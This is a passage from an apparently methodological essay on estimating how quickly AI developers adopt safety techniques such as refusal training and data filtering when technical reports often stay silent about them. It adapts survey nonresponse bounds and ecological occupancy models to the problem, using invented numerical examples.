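The atlas doesn't give separate lags for the two categories. Anyone could calculate them from its data, but the dates need checking first. The shortest lag it lists is 583 days (about 19 months), from the paper on YaRN, the method for handling longer texts, to its use in Llama 4 Maverick. Yet lambpetros estimates that grouped-query attention, also in the atlas, became standard practice in about 12 months. A technique can't become standard before its first deployment, so either that estimate is too short or the atlas is missing earlier products.

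Mixture of experts shows how much the choice of dates matters. The slowest deployment in the atlas is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came nine years after a January 2017 paper. lambpetros counts three years, from a January 2021 paper to around 2024, when the technique became mainstream. Developers had released several well-known models of this type before Kimi K2.6, so the nine-year lag applies to that product rather than to the industry as a whole.

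### Comparing techniques with similar visibility

The simplest correction is to compare safety training with a capability method that the files also omit, such as the Muon optimizer. In the invented example, two techniques with a detection rate of 40% would both appear to reach a quarter of models after 23.5 months. Both lags would be far too long, but the difference between them would correctly be zero. However, the detection rates need to be very close. If developers reported their optimizer 50% of the time and their refusal training 40% of the time, a false gap of seven months would remain.

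A researcher can also measure each technique against its own eventual level. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, did something similar for whole models, using 108,514 papers that cite them. A language model classified whether each paper used the cited model or only mentioned it. In a hand-labelled sample, the classifier found only 57.6% of the sentences that reported use. Trišović divided each model's yearly count by its highest yearly count, and argues that missed uses then lower the totals without systematically changing the shape of the curve.

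The same division works for d × F(t) if the observed share eventually levels off, because d multiplies both the current share and the final one and so cancels out. In the invented example, each technique reaches half of its final level after 16.6 months, whether the observer detects all adopters or 40% of them.

But the observer has to wait for the curve to level off, and d must stay constant until then. Trišović had to exclude models whose use was still rising from the estimates of time to peak, which removes slow cases. The method also sets both final levels to 100%, which hides any difference in how many developers eventually adopt each technique.

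### Treating silence as missing information

If a report doesn't mention a safety method, the cautious entry in a survey is "unknown". Statisticians treat people who don't answer a questionnaire in a similar way. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that when answers are missing, calculating an exact figure for a population usually requires untestable assumptions, but researchers can still calculate a range. Counting every missing answer as "no" gives the lowest value, and counting every one as "yes" gives the highest.

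Six of the ten model families in the survey by Casper and colleagues mention data curation for safety, so the true share of adopters is between 60% and 100%. None of the ten mentions tamper-resistant training, so the share for that is between 0% and 100%. The range for grouped-query attention would be almost zero, because a model's configuration file shows whether the model uses it.

Even the 60% depends on what counts as data curation. Some of the three paragraph-length descriptions are mainly about later safety fine-tuning. If all three were, the range for filtering before pretraining would be 30% to 100%.

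A range of 0% to 100% contains no information about how many developers use tamper-resistant training, but it prevents someone from reporting the share as zero. Manski (2003) writes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that drawing conclusions always requires assumptions as well as data. Assuming that silent developers resemble those who say something would narrow the range, but because the survey recorded only mentions, it would also put data curation at 100%, which is hard to believe. The evidence that existing tamper-resistant methods work poorly is a better basis for narrowing the range, and it suggests that the share is near the bottom.

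The same approach gives a range for an adoption lag. The latest possible date for reaching 25% adoption is when a quarter of developers have said they use the technique. The earliest is when confirmed adopters and silent developers together make up a quarter. Developers rarely announce that they didn't use a technique, so the earliest date is often the day it was published.

### Asking developers

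Developers who are asked directly whether they use a method can answer "no", which lowers the upper bound on the share that use it. If six of ten developers said they filter their data, two said they don't and two didn't reply, the share would be between 60% and 80%. A survey could also collect the release date of each developer's first model that used the method, since technical reports for later models often leave it out.

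The survey would need to ask specific questions, such as how many rounds of searching and retraining the developer carried out, because "adversarial training" has no agreed minimum. It could also ask about grouped-query attention as a control, because researchers can check those answers against the files of open-weight models. A question about the optimizer would show whether companies are more willing to disclose capability methods than safety methods.

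Survey answers are still developers' own statements. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that took part in the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Few of these organisations disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they documented matched real-world outcomes. A survey may therefore identify more of the true adopters but also add some false ones. Many companies might also decline to take part, as most did when the Transparency Index contacted them in 2025.

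### Estimating detection from repeated checks

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many sites have a species that a survey missed, a problem similar to estimating how many adopters have gone unseen. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) applies the method to records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at wetlands around Washington and Baltimore. Volunteers heard American toads at least once at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%. The method uses the pattern of silent visits to those ten sites to estimate how often volunteers fail to hear toads that are there, and then how many of the other 19 sites also had toads. It estimated that 49% of all the sites had toads, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

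To apply the method to models, let ψ be the share that use a technique and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that three different checks detect it when it is there. If the first and third checks find the technique in a model and the second doesn't, the probability of that result is

ψ × p₁ × (1 − p₂) × p₃

If no check finds it, either all three missed it or it isn't there:

ψ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + (1 − ψ)

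Multiplying the probabilities for all the models gives the probability of the whole set of results. A computer then finds the values of ψ and the detection rates that make these results most likely.

In another invented example, technical reports identify refusal training in 30 of 100 models, tests on the weights identify it in 24, and 12 models are in both groups. The reports found 12 of the 24 models that the weight tests found, which suggests that reports detect about half of all adopters. That would mean there are about 60 adopters, while counting the models identified by either check gives only 42.

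This estimate depends on several assumptions stated by MacKenzie and colleagues. A site must not gain or lose the species during the survey, which is easy to satisfy for a released set of weights but not for a closed model that its host can update. There must be no false detections, so the weight tests must not count a model that learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts in some other way. Detection at one site must also not depend on detection at another, an assumption that fails if one company wrote the reports for several of the models.

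The two checks also have to be independent for each model. A developer who trains heavily on refusals may both describe them at length and leave a clear trace in the weights, so both checks would find the same obvious cases. If the overlap were 20 models instead of 12, the estimate would fall from 60 adopters to 36, even if the true number were still 60. Having two people read the same technical report wouldn't help, because both would miss whatever the developer left out.

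In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, two visits per site gave reasonable estimates of the share of sites occupied by a species only if each visit had at least a 50% chance of detecting it. With five visits, a 30% chance was enough. When detection was poor, the estimated share sometimes approached 100%. *When Is a Species Declining?*, a study of reptiles, found that after six rounds of surveys, the share of sites with a sighting was very close to the estimated share occupied. With a 40% chance of detection each time, six independent checks would find about 95% of adopters. But researchers don't have six independent ways to detect refusal training, and they have even fewer for data filtering.

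*Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the method to estimate the rates at which a species arrives at new sites and disappears from others. For models, these would be the rates at which developers adopt and abandon a technique. A researcher could estimate both by running the same set of checks on each year's releases, instead of assuming that a developer adopted refusal training in the year someone first noticed it.

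### Telling missed adoption from real delay

Some techniques do take longer to spread. A developer can train an existing base model on refusal examples, but has to wait for the next pretraining run to use a new data filter. A survey that corrects for unequal visibility should preserve that delay.

The early part of an adoption curve can't show whether a technique is being adopted slowly or is just hard to detect. The table below compares the safety method from the invented example with a technique that the observer always detects but that is adopted much more slowly, with an average lag of 82 months. Both appear to reach 25% adoption at the same time.

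| Months since publication | Observed share: average lag 24 months, 40% detected | Observed share: average lag 82 months, all detected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16% | 14% |
| 23.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 36 | 31% | 36% |
| 60 | 37% | 52% |
| 120 | 40% | 77% |

With a few dozen models, an observer could not reliably tell these curves apart in the first three years. The difference is obvious after ten years, but by then the answer may no longer matter. Even a curve that levels off at 40% is ambiguous, because only 40% of developers may ever have wanted the technique.

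A faster way to find out is to investigate some of the silent developers thoroughly. Suppose an observer has recorded 40 adopters among 100 models. The observer picks 20 of the other 60 at random and asks their developers for training records, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If 9 of the 20 used the technique, about 27 of the 60 probably did, and the true share is near 67%. The records would also date those nine adoptions and so show whether the silent developers adopted later than those who wrote about it. If none of the 20 used the technique, it is unlikely that more than about 14% of the silent developers did, and most of the apparent delay would be real.
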